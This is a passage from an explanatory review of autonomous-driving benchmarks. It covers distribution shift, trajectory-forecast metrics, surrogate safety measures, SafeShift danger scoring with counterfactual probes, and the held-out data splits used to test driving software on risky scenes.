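# Benchmarks for distribution shift and safety scoring in autonomous driving

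## Background: scenarios, test sets and distribution shift

A driving benchmark is a fixed collection of traffic situations and rules for scoring software on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare programs that predict how other road users will move, and programs that steer an autonomous vehicle among them. Most of these programs learn from recordings. A car with cameras and laser scanners drives through a city, other software turns the sensor data into tracks of everything that moved, and a neural network learns from those tracks.

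Researchers usually test a driving network on held-out recordings from the same collection it was trained on. A good score shows that the network can handle traffic like that in its training data, which is mostly uneventful. Several research groups have therefore built tests that deliberately differ from the training data, but they disagree about how the tests should differ.

### What a scenario contains

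Suppose a car in a country that drives on the right is waiting at a junction to turn left, and one vehicle is approaching from the opposite direction. The waiting car's recording of the next ten seconds or so is a scenario, and the car itself is the ego vehicle.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, divide a scenario into three parts. The tracks record every road user's position, and usually its heading and speed, at each time step, typically ten times a second. The map gives the lanes and their connections. The remaining information describes the task, most importantly which road users are the targets, whose movement the software must forecast. A cutoff time divides each track into a history, which the software receives, and a future, which it does not.

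Trajectory prediction forecasts that future. The oncoming driver might keep going, slow down or turn off, so a predictor normally outputs several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning chooses a path for the ego vehicle, and the software has to commit to one option, either go now or wait. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) add in *nuPlan* that a planner needs a goal. Another car at a junction may be equally likely to turn left or right, but the ego vehicle has a route to follow. In a conventional system the planner uses the predictor's output, so a wrong forecast of the oncoming car can lead to a dangerous turn. End-to-end systems produce a path directly from camera images.

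Four datasets and simulators recur in this field. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities. The software is given one second of history and forecasts the next eight. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi et al., 2023) provides 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, each with five seconds of history and six to forecast. nuPlan, described in full in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024), combines a simulator with 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros et al., 2017) introduced the open-source simulator of the same name, which has artificial towns, weather and traffic. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*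 (2026) still describes it as a standard research platform.

### Distribution shift, and why a random split hides it

Every collection of driving recordings has its own mix of situations, such as a lot of lane following, some left turns and very few ambulances. Statistically, this mix is a probability distribution over scenarios. Distribution shift means that P, the distribution behind the training data, differs from Q, the distribution behind the test data or actual use.

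A test measures average error over its own distribution. Suppose a predictor is off by 1 metre in routine scenarios and by 10 metres in an unusual type that makes up 1% of the recordings. The average error is 1.09 metres, which looks fine. In a district where the unusual type makes up 20% of the traffic, the same predictor averages 2.8 metres.

If one dataset is split at random, as Wilson and colleagues did with Argoverse 2 (80% for training, 10% for tuning, 10% for testing), the training and test sets are two samples from the same P. The unusual type makes up 1% of each, and any situation missing from the recordings is also missing from the test. Navarro and colleagues measured how easy such a test is. They trained five predictors on a random split of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, and the error at the end of the forecast differed by no more than 1.3% between the tuning data and the test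 data. The same error rose by 11 to 21% on average on three test sets that they had chosen or altered to differ from the training data.

A split can also fail by leaking training material into the test set. The standard method assumes that training and test data are independent samples. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists ways in which driving data break this assumption, including near-identical images from one sequence and recordings from the same part of a city. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report an extreme case in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a split that kept training and test locations apart. They then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes,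 which neither had trained on. The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when their training data excluded the test locations. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. For the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points in places where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere.

Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one leading model, on a benchmark that partly uses scenes re-rendered from positions off the recorded path. But when Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on unaltered recordings with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The experiments used different models and test scenes, so both results may be right, but the evidence that models memorise places is strong on unaltered recordings.

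### Three kinds of shift

**New surroundings** are roads, cities or weather absent from the training data. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner only on data from Las Vegas and tested it in simulation in all four nuPlan cities. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left and so right turns cross oncoming traffic. CARLA included a similar test from the start. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained driving software in one artificial town and tested it in another, partly in weather that was not used in training.

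**New behaviour by others** can occur on a familiar road. Pittsburgh drivers have their own custom about who goes first when someone turns left, so a predictor from another city may misjudge the oncoming car even if the junction looks ordinary. The mix of road users also varies. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit in winter. Tests that move a predictor to a new place usually change roads and behaviour together. *STEP* (2025) tests predictors trained mostly on US traffic on a German roundabout dataset, and *Beyond Features* (2025) compares what transfers between German and US "driving cultures". If a predictor scores worse in such a test, either change could be the cause.

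**States reached through the vehicle's own errors** arise only when software drives. Suppose a planner that learned by imitating people stops half a metre too far into a junction. Its cameras now show a view that no human driver in the training data had, so its next output is less reliable and may take it further off course. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) attributes this to the training method, which minimises error on the states the expert visited, whereas the learner's small mistakes lead to states the expert never showed. *CRAFT* (2026) calls this "policy-induced distribution shift", where a policy is the rule by which the software acts. According to *LaWanle* (2026), one common remedy is to add demonstrations of recovery from a disturbed position. Karnchanachari and colleagues found that such measures had not eliminated the problem for their planners.

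### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the software receives a recorded situation and outputs a path, which the evaluator compares with what the human driver did. The path has no further effect, because the next step starts with the ego vehicle back where the human driver was. A planner that stops too far into a junction therefore gets a small penalty but doesn't have to continue from that position. Open-loop tests can show how the software responds to new surroundings and new behaviour by other road users, but they cannot show errors building up.

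In a closed-loop test, the output moves a simulated vehicle, so the next situation depends on where that vehicle ends up. nuPlan offers two versions, which differ in how other road users move. In the non-reactive version, they repeat their recorded movements, even if they drive into an ego vehicle that is waiting where the human driver had already moved on. In the reactive version, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed based on its distance to the car ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

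The choice of test can reverse a ranking. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' results, a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop, against 0.30 for a simple planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the simple planner led by 0.76 to 0.67. It had some advantage there because the simulated traffic used much the same formula, but it also led, by 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

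### Measuring a forecast

Displacement error is the distance between a predicted position and the recorded one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. Suppose the oncoming car at the junction travels at 10 metres per second, and a predictor produces two forecasts for the next three seconds.

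| Distance travelled after | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | | |
| Forecast A: keeps going | 9 m | 18 m | 27 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| Forecast B: brakes | 8 m | 13 m | 15 m | 8 m | 15 m |

Because several futures are plausible, most benchmarks use best-of-K scoring, in which the predictor may submit K forecasts, often six, and only the closest counts. The resulting errors are called minADE and minFDE, here 2 and 3 metres. They would be the same even if the predictor had given the braking forecast a probability of 90%, in which case a planner that relied on it would have turned in front of a moving car. Ettinger and colleagues also showed that minADE improves simply because the predictor may submit more forecasts. Some benchmarks therefore add a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final error, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave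 to its best forecast. With *p* at 0.1, the penalty raises the score only from 3 to 3.81, which is a small increase for such a dangerous error.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast comes close enough. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 metres from the recorded end point, so the example is a miss, even though forecast A has the right manoeuvre. The Waymo benchmark sets separate limits for sideways error and error along the road, and scales both with speed and with time into the future.

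The collision rate compares a forecast with the recorded paths of other road users. In one example, the ego vehicle turned behind the oncoming car and, at three seconds, was crossing that car's lane at the 15-metre mark. Forecast B puts the oncoming car at the same spot at that moment, which counts as a collision even though the two vehicles did not collide on the road. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) averages collisions over all predicted paths, which gives 0.5 here. Navarro and colleagues count a collision when a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user. Closed-loop tests of a planner count collisions involving its own simulated vehicle, and benchmarks usually combine these with progress, comfort and rule-keeping in a composite score.

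### Why recordings contain so little danger

Most traffic is people driving straight ahead at a steady speed. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company, for construction zones, debris, cars cutting in and other uncommon events. Automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted roughly a third of those, or about 0.03% of the total. These events belong to the long tail of driving, the many kinds of situation that are each rare, and most of them still end without harm.

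The way companies collect data makes dangerous scenes even rarer. The nuPlan drivers had instructions to drive safely, and the dataset leaves out night and heavy rain because these would have degraded the automatic labels. The Waymo and Argoverse 2 teams searched their logs for interesting interactions, so their datasets contain more interaction than ordinary traffic, but Stoler and colleagues still judged most Waymo scenes benign. This selection also means that average results on these datasets don't represent averages over real miles. Since crashes are nearly absent, ranking recordings by danger requires surrogate safety measures such as time to collision.

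Researchers have proposed four ways to build a harder test. The first is to take the riskiest or least familiar scenes from existing recordings and keep them out of training. Stoler and colleagues favour this because simulated road users behave artificially and invented scenes are seldom as realistic and difficult as real ones. The second is to design new situations in a simulator because, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, nobody can stage a child running in front of a car on a real road. The third is to generate dangerous scenarios automatically, with algorithms that alter the traffic until the software under test fails. The fourth is to sample situations in proportion to their real frequency, since only then does a failure rate translate directly into crashes per mile, though proving safety this way requires an enormous number of miles.

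## Scoring recorded traffic for danger

Researchers have to rank recordings by risk before they can put the riskiest ones in a test set. Navarro and colleagues use two functions for this. A characterisation function turns each scenario into a number, vector or label, and a splitting function uses the result to assign the scenario to the training set or the held-out test set. Researchers can change either function without changing the other. Characterisation functions can also measure things other than danger, such as the shape of the road network or the number of bystanders.

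Stoler and colleagues argue that recorded traffic contains more danger than it appears to. Suppose a driver notices brake lights far ahead and slows down early. The recording shows a car slowing gently with plenty of room, so a search for hard braking or narrow gaps would miss it. If the driver had been looking at a phone, the car might have hit the one in front. Stoler and colleagues therefore want a score that identifies both near misses and scenes in which someone's foresight prevented one. Such scenes are presumably much more common than near misses. To expose the danger that foresight removed, a researcher has to invent only one road user's movement and can leave everyone else's as recorded.

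### Measures that stand in for a crash

The usual surrogate safety measures go back to accident research that began in the 1970s (Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein, 2022, *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*). Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 20 metres behind another travelling at 10 m/s.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users hit each other if both keep their current speed and path. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing the gap at 5 m/s, the TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds.

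Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, so it doesn't depend on the leader's speed. Here it is 20 / 15 = 1.33 seconds.

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the gentlest steady braking that would prevent a collision if the leader kept its speed. The follower has to lose its closing speed, Δ*v*, within the gap, *d*. Braking at a rate *a* uses up Δ*v*² / 2*a* of the gap, and setting this equal to *d* gives *a* = Δ*v*² / 2*d*. In the example, that is 25 / 40 = 0.625 m/s², well below the 4 m/s² above which Glasmacher and colleagues treat braking as unusual at speeds up to 50 km/h.

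These measures can disagree. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with 10 metres between them, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But the headway is a third of a second, which leaves the follower almost no time to react if the leader brakes. Regulators in several countries use headway in recommendations and as a threshold for fines, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures.

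Crossing paths need a different measure. Suppose a car turning left at 5 m/s is 10 metres from the point where its path crosses that of an oncoming car. The oncoming car is 30 metres from the same point and moving at 10 m/s. At constant speed they arrive after 2 and 3 seconds, so the difference in time to the conflict point is 1 second. The cars would miss each other, so the time to collision is infinite, but most drivers would find a one-second margin uncomfortable. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* therefore rates time to collision as much less valid at intersections than when one car follows another. The review also describes post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it, and is used after the event.

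Older versions of the conflict-point measure need a map with the crossing points already marked. Glasmacher and colleagues instead find every point where two road users' actual paths overlap, allowing for vehicle size, and keep the smallest time difference. This also works for pedestrians and cyclists, who often cross where no map would mark a conflict.

### How SafeShift combines them

SafeShift, the method that Stoler and colleagues applied to about 170,000 Waymo scenarios, reduces each scene to one number. It first assigns each road user to a likely sequence of lanes, because some later calculations depend on lanes. It then computes two sets of features at every time step.

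Individual features describe one road user. They include speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), waiting time, the difference from the speed limit and the share of time spent following a lane. Another feature measures how unusual the path is by its distance from the nearest cluster of typical movements. Social features describe a pair of road users. They are the four measures above, a count of collisions (defined as overlapping paths) and a measure of how unusual the pair's joint movement is. SafeShift also applies the conflict-point measure to fixed places such as crosswalks and stop signs. Time to collision and headway were only weakly correlated in the Waymo data, which is a reason to keep both.

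Stoler and colleagues then turn the features into a score in five steps.

1. They make every feature rise with danger, by using 1/TTC in place of TTC, for example.
2. For each feature, they keep only its highest value over the scenario.
3. They multiply these maxima by fixed weights and add them up. This gives an individual score for each road user and a social score for each pair.
4. A road user's trajectory score is its individual score plus its social scores with everyone else in the scene.
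5. The scene score is a weighted sum of all trajectory scores, which they normalise by the number of road users present. The weights fall with distance from the road users whose movement the software must predict. Someone who comes within 5 metres of such a target counts four times as much as someone who stays 20 metres away.

The weights in step 3 come from Glasmacher and colleagues. They gave a headway of one second the value 1 and scaled everything else by how critical and interesting they judged it to be, and they acknowledge that such weights tend to be subjective. Headway contributes 1 divided by its value in seconds, time to collision contributes 2 divided by its value, and required deceleration contributes a fifth of its value. For the two cars above, these three measures add 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.375 to the pair's social score.

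Because step 2 takes the maximum, each pair's score depends only on its most dangerous moment. A pair whose time to collision drops to 2 seconds for an instant ranks above a pair that stays at 2.1 seconds for five seconds. Adding up the time spent below 3 seconds would reverse that order. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists several ways to summarise a measure over time, including the mean and various quantiles, and concludes that it is not yet known which is best.

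Dividing by the number of road users keeps scenes from scoring higher just because they are crowded. But distant cars add very little to the weighted sum while still counting fully in the divisor, so the same near miss scores lower on a busy street than on a quiet one.

SafeShift's scene score also isn't specific to the ego vehicle, so it can be high when two other cars nearly collide somewhere the ego vehicle can safely ignore them. Navarro and colleagues therefore changed the method for their own benchmark to score each scenario from the ego vehicle's perspective, so that a high score reflects dangers its driver has to deal with.

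### What if the driver had not reacted?

The steps so far would still miss the driver who braked early. For such cases, Stoler and colleagues use a counterfactual probe, which replaces one road user's recorded future with a path at constant speed along its lane. The new path resembles that of a distracted driver who stays in lane but doesn't react to anything. The probe measures progress along the lane's centre line, so a car keeps following a bend. Pedestrians and others without a lane continue in a straight line.

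Suppose the leader in the worked case slows from 10 to 5 m/s. In the recording, the follower also brakes, and none of the measures gets worse. The probe keeps the follower at 15 m/s. In reality the gap would shrink as the leader slowed, but leaving it at 20 metres makes the effect of speed easier to see.

| | Recorded: leader at 10 m/s | Probe: leader at 5 m/s, follower still at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
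| Time to collision | 4 s | 2 s |
| Time headway | 1.33 s | 1.33 s |
| Deceleration to avoid a crash | 0.625 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Weighted sum of the three | 1.375 | 2.25 |

Doubling the closing speed halves the time to collision and quadruples the required deceleration. Headway stays the same because it ignores the leader's speed. The table shows a single moment, but SafeShift runs the constant-speed path to the end of the scenario and keeps the worst values, including any collision along the way.

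Stoler and colleagues pair each road user's constant-speed path with the recorded paths of the others, which they call asymmetric scoring. Changing one path at a time matters when, for example, two cars are travelling at the same speed and the leader brakes for a pedestrian. If both cars were given constant-speed paths, the braking would disappear from the scene and so would the danger. They also score the recording alone and keep the higher of the two scores, which gives the "asymmetric combined" score. This preserves scenes in which somebody braked hard, because a constant-speed path has no acceleration and would erase that evidence. Predictors' collision rates more than doubled on the scenes the combined score ranked highest, so it selects something that a random split does not.

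A high score from the probe means that safety depended on someone reacting. This is true both for the foresighted driver and for anyone who joins a queue at a red light.

These measures have no agreed threshold for danger. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark with scenarios generated by language models, classes a time to collision below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and sets the limit for a near miss at 1 second. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) counts any scenario with a minimum time to collision below 3 seconds as a near miss. The 2 seconds in the table would be safe by the first standard and a near miss by the second. SafeShift adds up the values without a cut-off, although choosing the weights still requires a similar judgement.

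### One toolkit for several datasets

SafeShift's code was built around the Waymo format. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into an open-source toolkit that first converts any dataset into a common format. The scoring code stays the same, so adding a dataset mostly means writing one converter.

The toolkit's developers also changed the scoring. They cap each measure and recalibrate the caps and weights from the values in each dataset. The caps matter most for the required deceleration, because its formula divides by the gap. A closing speed of 2 m/s at a distance of 10 centimetres already gives 20 m/s², which is the toolkit's cap and well beyond what a car's brakes can do. In each of the three datasets they examined, fewer than 5% of the ego vehicle's interactions reached that cap, while 60 to 80% had a value around zero. The toolkit also gives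 extra weight to interactions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Without this, a slow-moving pedestrian can easily get a lower score than a fast car, although a collision would be far worse for the pedestrian.

The toolkit runs the probe as a separate step. It first gives the ego vehicle a constant-velocity path and scores that path against every other road user, then does the same for each other road user against the ego vehicle. It skips pairs that don't involve the ego vehicle to save computing time. The toolkit treats a change as critical if it raises the interaction score by more than a set amount, and keeps only the change with the largest effect.

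Navarro and colleagues ran this on 5,000 scenarios from each of three datasets, all at ten time steps per second.

| | Waymo | Argoverse 2 | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario length | 9.1 s | 11.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Typical number of ego–vehicle pairs per scenario | 31.5 | 25.8 | 20.6 |
| Typical number of pedestrians per scenario | 3.4 | 2.8 | 21.0 |
| Non-reacting ego vehicle raised danger most | 34.4% | 28.3% | 19.7% |

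In another 36 to 40% of scenarios in each dataset, the largest critical increase came from another road user failing to react. The rest, roughly a quarter of the Waymo scenarios and two-fifths of the nuPlan ones, had no critical change. The percentages in the last row are minimums because the software keeps only one change per scenario. The ego vehicle's failure to react may also have raised the danger in scenarios where another road user's failure raised it more.

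The figures support the claim that many uneventful recordings would have become riskier if one person had not reacted. The differences between the datasets are harder to interpret. Navarro and colleagues suggest that traffic density explains the gap, since an inattentive driver does the most harm where other vehicles are close, and the number of vehicle pairs falls in the same order. But the length of the probe may fall in that order too. The usual cutoff leaves 8 seconds of future in a Waymo scenario and 6 in Argoverse 2, and nuPlan scenarios last only 6 seconds in total. If the toolkit uses those cutoffs, a non-reacting car in the Waymo data has more time to run into something. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the rates for other road users were similar in all three datasets.

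Waymo had the most high-scoring scenarios, and the probe raised its scores the most. In nuPlan, even a critical change usually raised the score only slightly. Navarro and colleagues suspect that a probe aimed at pedestrians and cyclists would expose more of the danger in nuPlan, which has several times as many pedestrians per scenario as the other datasets. Recalibration makes scores harder to compare across datasets, because a score of 10 may represent different levels of physical danger in two datasets with different limits.

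### Rare behaviour

Glasmacher and colleagues, whose weights SafeShift uses, looked more broadly for anything interesting in recordings made from above at fixed places, such as a junction or roundabout. Their software checks every road user for fourteen kinds of event, including short headways, hard cornering, driving on a pavement and following an unusual path. It combines the results into three scores.

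The interaction score adds up the measures of conflict and rises further if a road user has to deal with several others at once. It also depends on how constrained those others are. For example, a car joining a motorway is in more difficulty if the car blocking its way can't change lanes either. For a whole trajectory, the software adds up only the increases in this score over time, so a car that follows another at a steady distance scores once for getting close, however long it stays there.

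The anomaly score depends on where an event happens, since stopping is normal in front of a crosswalk but not on a motorway. The software divides the site into regions and multiplies each event's value by a rarity weight, *U* / *M*^1.5, where *U* is the number of road users who passed through the region and *M* is the number of events of that kind there. If 1,000 road users pass through, the weight is 1 when 100 of them trigger the event and 125 when only four do.

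The relevance score multiplies interaction by anomaly and adds a smaller contribution from each. A U-turn on an empty road is unusual but harmless, and dense traffic at a steady speed involves a lot of interaction but little that is unusual. A U-turn in dense traffic gets a high relevance score.

Scoring scenes by rarity also picks out errors in the data, because errors are rare too. One of the scenes ranked most unusual contained a bird that the tracking software had labelled as a pedestrian. Four of the ten most relevant scenes in inD, a German dataset, came from wrong detections and apparent collisions that never happened. Any score based on extremes can have the same problem, so someone needs to check the top-ranked scenes before using them as a test. SafeShift leaves out the regional part of this method because that part needs city-wide coordinates, which the Waymo data don't provide.

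### Surprise potential

Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, also ask what would have happened if someone had moved differently. But where SafeShift leaves the other road users on their recorded paths, Ding and colleagues use a prediction model to estimate how they would respond. Their score is

*S*(*ξ*) = *D*(*F*(*ξ*), *F*(*G*(*ξ*))).

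Here *ξ* is the scenario, *G* changes one road user's movement, *F* is a model that forecasts where everyone will go, and *D* measures the difference between two sets of forecasts. The score is low if changing the ego vehicle's movement hardly affects the forecasts for other road users. A large change in their forecasts means their behaviour depends heavily on the ego vehicle, and an unexpected move by it could force them to brake or swerve.

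Ding and colleagues tried eight versions of *G*. Some deleted the vehicle or continued it at constant speed. The best version replaced its recorded past with short pieces of real driving from elsewhere in the data, such as a lane change or a left turn, and rejected any piece that left the road or caused a collision. For *D*, the Wasserstein distance worked best. It measures the least movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, weighting each portion of probability by the square of the distance it moves. If the change moves 40% of the probability from "keeps going" to "brakes", and the two forecasts lie 15 metres apart, the result is about 0.4 × 15² = 90.

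To test the scores, five people each compared 1,000 pairs of scenarios from nuScenes, another driving dataset, and chose the more interactive scenario in each pair. Ding and colleagues trained a model on these choices and used it to rank the validation scenarios. The best version of surprise potential had a rank correlation above 0.82 with the model's ranking, while time to collision, distance to the nearest road user and other simple rules were all below 0.3.

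This is good evidence that surprise potential measures interaction. It doesn't show that time to collision is a poor measure of danger, because nobody asked the five people about danger, and drivers can interact a great deal safely, as when two considerate drivers sort out who goes first at a junction. In a second experiment, which addresses danger more directly, Ding and colleagues divided the scenarios into five groups by score and ran two planners on them, one that kept its lane and speed and one that learned from data. For both planners, the average time to collision fell as the score rose.

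The method relies on its prediction model. When it wrongly ranked a scene as interactive, Ding and colleagues usually traced the error to an unstable forecast, which changed a lot after a small change in the input.

### Safe distances from formal rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. It translates this duty into mathematics through five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is limited.

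For one car behind another, they imagine a bad but reasonable case. The leader brakes as hard as anyone could fairly expect, at a rate *b*max. During a response time *ρ*, the follower hasn't reacted and may even be accelerating, at a rate of up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*min. The safe distance is whatever keeps the cars apart until both have stopped:

*d* = *v*r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*r + *aρ*)² / 2*b*min − *v*f² / 2*b*max,

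or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*r and *v*f. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

In the worked case, the follower travels at 15 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s. If the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, the safe distance is 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 6.3 = 45.9 metres. The actual gap is 20 metres, so RSS classes the situation as dangerous, although the time to collision is 4 seconds and the required deceleration is slight. Those two measures assume the leader will keep its speed, whereas RSS allows for it braking hard.

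Whether a gap counts as safe depends on the parameters. If the follower is an automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the safe distance falls to 13.7 metres and the same gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who want regulators to help set the values, describe this as a trade-off. Assuming the leader can brake extremely hard covers more real situations but requires gaps too large for traffic to flow normally.

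When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a follower that does this will never hit the leader, provided that the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than the formula assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a similar proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a driving technique.

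Because its conditions are checkable, RSS can also serve as a characterisation function that labels each moment of a recording as safe or dangerous. Unlike SafeShift's weights, its formula follows from stated physical assumptions, which a critic can dispute one at a time. But a yes-or-no label can't rank scenes, so a researcher would also have to measure how far the gap fell short, or for how long. RSS also identifies who failed to respond properly. This matters for testing a planner, since a crash the planner could not have prevented is weak evidence of how well it drives.

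### Describing a scenario without judging it

A danger score doesn't show what happened in a scene. A tailgater on a motorway and a cyclist turning across traffic may get the same score, but a test set full of tailgaters would be a poor test of how a system handles other situations. Engineers therefore also describe scenarios by their contents.

The 6-Layer Model, which grew out of the German research project PEGASUS, is one such scheme. PEGASUS dealt with motorways, and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended the model to cities. Its layers are:

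1. the road network, with its permanent signs and markings
2. roadside structures such as buildings and guardrails
3. temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks
4. dynamic objects, including vehicles, people and animals
5. environmental conditions such as rain and light
6. digital information, including the current state of traffic lights

A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands beside the road, layer 4 while it is falling and layer 3 once it lies across the lane. Scholtes and colleagues leave out goals, values and expectations about how anyone will behave, so that engineers who disagree about what is dangerous can still share a description. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds on the six layers with an ontology, a formal, machine-searchable catalogue of the things in traffic and the relations between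 them.

Such descriptions also help define a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. A robotaxi's domain might be city streets, below a certain speed and without snow. A developer can compare the domain with the test scenarios layer by layer to see which conditions are missing from the tests.

The layers also help show what danger scores leave out. SafeShift's features come almost entirely from layers 1 and 4, the roads and the movements on them. A car needs much more distance to stop on an icy road, but its time to collision is the same as on a dry road if the speeds and gap are the same.

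## Holding out the riskiest or least familiar recordings

Once researchers have scored or described a set of recordings, the simplest way to build a harder test is to keep one end of the range out of training and test on it. All the movements in such a test were recorded on real roads. By contrast, as Navarro and colleagues point out, a predictor that fails against simulated road users may be failing on movements no driver would make. Re-splitting one dataset also keeps the data format fixed. Between datasets, the labelling software and often the length of the history change along with the traffic, and any of these changes could raise a predictor's error.

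In ControlledShifts, Navarro and colleagues give all such tests one general form, *f*(*c*(*s*)). The characterisation function *c* describes the scenario *s*, and the splitting function *f* uses that description to assign the scenario to the seen part of the data, for training and tuning, or to the unseen part, for the test. If *c*(*s*) is a danger score, *f* can withhold every scenario above the 85th percentile. If *c*(*s*) is a list of numbers describing the road network, *f* can withhold whole groups of similar networks. To create a new test, researchers only need a new pair of functions, and they can compare results across tests because all the tests use the same recordings.

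### Splitting by danger

Stoler and colleagues believe they were the first to split driving data by danger, in SafeShift (2024). They ranked about 170,000 Waymo scenarios by danger score and held out the top 20%, or about 35,000, for testing. They trained two predictors on the rest: MTR, which led the Waymo leaderboard at the time, and A-VRNN, a recurrent neural network with much larger errors. For comparison, they also split the data at random and by clusters of similar road layouts and paths, as Ye, Zhou and Wang did in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (2023). The table gives collision rates on seen tuning data, then on the held-out test data.

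| Split | Recorded tracks | MTR | A-VRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.057 → 0.058 |
| Clusters | 0.009 → 0.007 | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.062 → 0.049 |
| Danger score | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.042 → 0.099 |

MTR's collision rate more than doubled on the riskiest scenes, but its average displacement error rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres and its final displacement error stayed at 1.59 metres. A benchmark that reported displacement alone would have shown almost no difference. Collisions fell with the cluster split, and Stoler and colleagues suspect this is because the clusters are unrelated to danger.

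The recorded tracks also occasionally "collide", presumably because of tracking errors and very close passes. These apparent collisions are more than three times as frequent in the riskiest scenes, partly because the danger score includes overlapping tracks as a feature.

The doubling could have two causes. Risky scenes contain more to hit, and a predictor with no risky scenes in its training data may handle them worse. SafeShift's results suggest that the first cause explains most of the increase. The split puts 80% of scenarios in the seen part and 20% in the test, so MTR's average collision rate over both is 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.055. When MTR was trained on a random sample of all scenarios, its rate was 0.061 to 0.062. Removing the riskiest scenes from its training data therefore doesn't seem to have caused more collisions overall, and the same calculation for A-VRNN gives a similar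 result (0.053 against 0.057 to 0.058). The comparison is rough because the published rates are averages of separate figures for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A direct test would be to train one copy of a predictor with the risky scenes and one without, then run both on the same risky scenes, much as Poh and colleagues did for locations.

Stoler and colleagues repeated the experiment with different versions of the score to see how much the counterfactual probe contributes. MTR's collision rate on the held-out scenes was 0.088 when they ranked scenes by recorded movements alone, 0.097 when they gave every road user a constant-speed path, and 0.099 when they changed one road user at a time. The full score, which also keeps the recorded version if that is more dangerous, gave 0.100. So the probe finds scenes with more predicted collisions, but ordinary surrogate measures account for most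 of the effect. The difference between 0.099 and 0.100 is too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

They also tried to train predictors that would collide less, by making three changes:

- Errors count for more in training if the road user has a high danger score.
- The predictor receives the danger score of each road user's constant-speed path as an extra input.
- A new training term rewards the predictor for giving the most confidence to the forecast that hits the fewest others.

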